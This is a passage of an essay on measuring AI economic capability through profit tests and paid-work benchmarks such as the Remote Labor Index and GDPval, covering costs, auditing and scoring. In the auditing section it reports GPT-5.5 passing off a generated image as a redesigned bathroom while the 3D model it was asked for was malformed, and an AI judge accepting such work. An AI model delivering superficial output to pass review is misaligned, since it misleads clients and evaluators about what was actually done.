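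This is probably the most expensive rule. Mazeika and colleagues avoided most of the cost by buying work that freelancers had already done, paying an average of $41 per project for work originally worth $633. A profit test can't use the accounts of past businesses this way, since those businesses started with different amounts of money in a different market. The freelancers had earned about $22 an hour. At that rate, a month of full-time work costs about $3,500, and having 20 people each run three businesses for a month apiece would cost $210,000.

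Equal access is also hard to define because a model, unlike a person, may not remember what happened the day before. The software around a model, called its harness, determines what it can keep. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with a harness that let it carry forward its own notes and 99.9% with one that also preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The reasoning effort also differed, but the higher score came at the lower setting. Profit likewise depends on both the model and its harness, so the tester should publish both.

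### Counting costs and auditing the money

A business can look profitable because somebody else is paying for part of it, so the accounts should include computing, staff time, rent and anything else the tester supplies free. For example, Mazeika and colleagues' benchmark, the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, measures "dollars earned" by adding up what human freelancers charged for each project that the AI completes. Manus, the best agent at launch, earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. That is revenue, with no computing costs subtracted, and it averages about $7 for each of 240 attempts. Scale Labs gives the benchmark's computing budget as up to $30 per project. If Manus had used more than about a quarter of that budget on average, it would have lost money.

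The result of a profit test that counts every cost depends on prices. If computing becomes cheaper, a model that failed last year can pass this year without changing. Reporting profit before and after computing costs would show this.

The tester also needs an audit of how the money was made, to catch fraud and to find out how much of the work people did. Reading through a long run takes people so much time that it is tempting to give the job to another AI. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes what happened when the organization, which runs the freelance benchmark with Scale Labs, built an AI judge for the projects. The judge was adjusted to match human evaluators on four older models. On newer ones it was far too generous:

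| Model | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. Anyone who opened the 3D file could see this, while AI judges are still poor at operating 3D software. An AI auditor that was reliable on last year's agents might similarly miss this year's tricks. The AI judge did rank the AI models in nearly the right order, so an AI could still help choose which runs people should read.

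### Tests built from paid work

Some researchers test the market-value claim directly, without a business, by giving AI work that people get paid to do. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark by Mazeika and colleagues, covers 23 of the 64 categories of work on the freelance site Upwork, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it.

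The best score was 2.5% at launch in October 2025. By October 2026, according to Scale Labs, Opus 5.5 had reached 21.25%, GPT-6 Astra 20.83% and Fable 5.1 17.92%. The top two were one project apart. Some of the earlier rise, to Fable 5's 15.8%, may have come from better test conditions, because the Center for AI Safety raised the budget to $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, and added a second agent that criticized the first agent's drafts until they improved.

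Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because two evaluators who each accepted 3% of the work at random would agree about 94% of the time. Agreement will be stronger evidence now that a fifth of the projects pass.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) took a similar approach, using tasks based on the work of professionals in 44 occupations. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 matched or beat the human expert 84.9% of the time on this test. The same model completed 6.25% of the freelance projects. Much of the difference probably comes from how much each test gives the model. OpenAI acknowledges that GDPval allows only one attempt, so the model doesn't need to build up context or improve a draft. The freelance projects also require video, 3D models and other files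 that language models handle badly.

Tests that make the AI find its own information tend to produce lower scores. Under30CEO reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis released one called GDPx in November 2026. In its finance example, the model has to search about 2,000 files on the purchase of a snack company, as a junior employee would. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tests AI on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly. Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* covers 55 sub-industries.

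| Test | Best result found | Meaning of the result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | Output as good as the expert's, or better |
| Epoch AI's staff tasks | 65% (Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) | Average share of the marking criteria met |
| Knowledge Work | 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) | Tasks passed |
| Remote Labor Index | 21.25% (Opus 5.5) | Projects a client would accept |
| GDPx | 12% (Opus 5.5) | Long assignments completed |

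The scoring matters as well as the tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon's average score on Knowledge Work was 77.4%, but it passed fewer than half of the tasks. A client who needs the whole job done would care more about the pass rate.

### Breadth without initiative or rivals

Paid-work tests cover a much wider range of tasks than running a shop does. A program that only makes logos could pass only the logo projects in the Remote Labor Index, so few narrow systems could score 80%. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI able to do all current remote work, and not merely fitted to the test, would probably have general skills that carried over to new jobs. The pocket calculator, by contrast, replaced people who did sums for a living but could not do the jobs they took next.

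A low score is harder to interpret. The successes at launch were mostly in audio, images, report writing and data collection, and a few specialized tools might have done as well. A tester also can't assume that an AI able to finish long projects can finish short ones. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall on projects that took professionals longer. The models still could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

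These tests leave out initiative. Before the AI starts, somebody has already found the client, agreed the price, written the brief and gathered the files. The Remote Labor Index also excludes tutoring because it requires contact with the client, project management because it requires a team, and search engine optimization (making a website easy to find) because the results take too long to judge. In the real-money trials, agents struggled most with finding customers, a skill that the benchmark omits and that a profit test is best placed to measure.

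Rivals are missing too. "Dollars earned" pays the AI the freelancer's old price, as if nobody else could use the same model and charge less. Mazeika and colleagues have another measure, "autoflation", that comes closer to what competition would do:

$$\text{autoflation} = 1 - \frac{\sum \min(c_H,\, c_{AI})}{\sum c_H}$$

Autoflation is the percentage by which AI lowers the total cost of a set of projects. Each project is counted at the price the human charged or the cost of the cheapest AI that can complete it, whichever is lower. Suppose there are five projects at $200 each, and an AI can complete one of them for $20. The total cost falls from $1,000 to $820, so autoflation is 18%. "Dollars earned" would credit the AI with $200, but if several sellers offered the same AI, most of the $180 difference would go to the client. Neither measure tests whether the AI could respond to a competitor's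 price.

Paid-work tests and profit tests can also rank the same models differently. On its own version of GDPval, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Elo ratings are based on head-to-head comparisons, and on the usual scale a 45-point gap means graders would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. Yet Astra earned much more than Sol in Vending-Bench 2. Astra took about half as many steps per task as Sol on GDPval, which may have hurt its documents more than its vending business.

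A tester could combine both kinds of evidence. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a high score on paid work has a likelihood ratio of 20 and a profit in one unfamiliar business has a ratio of 5. Together they would have a ratio of 100 and raise a 10% belief that the system is general to about 92%. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if, among systems that aren't general, those that pass one test are no more likely to pass the other. A developer would break that condition by training its model on both freelance projects and simulated shops.
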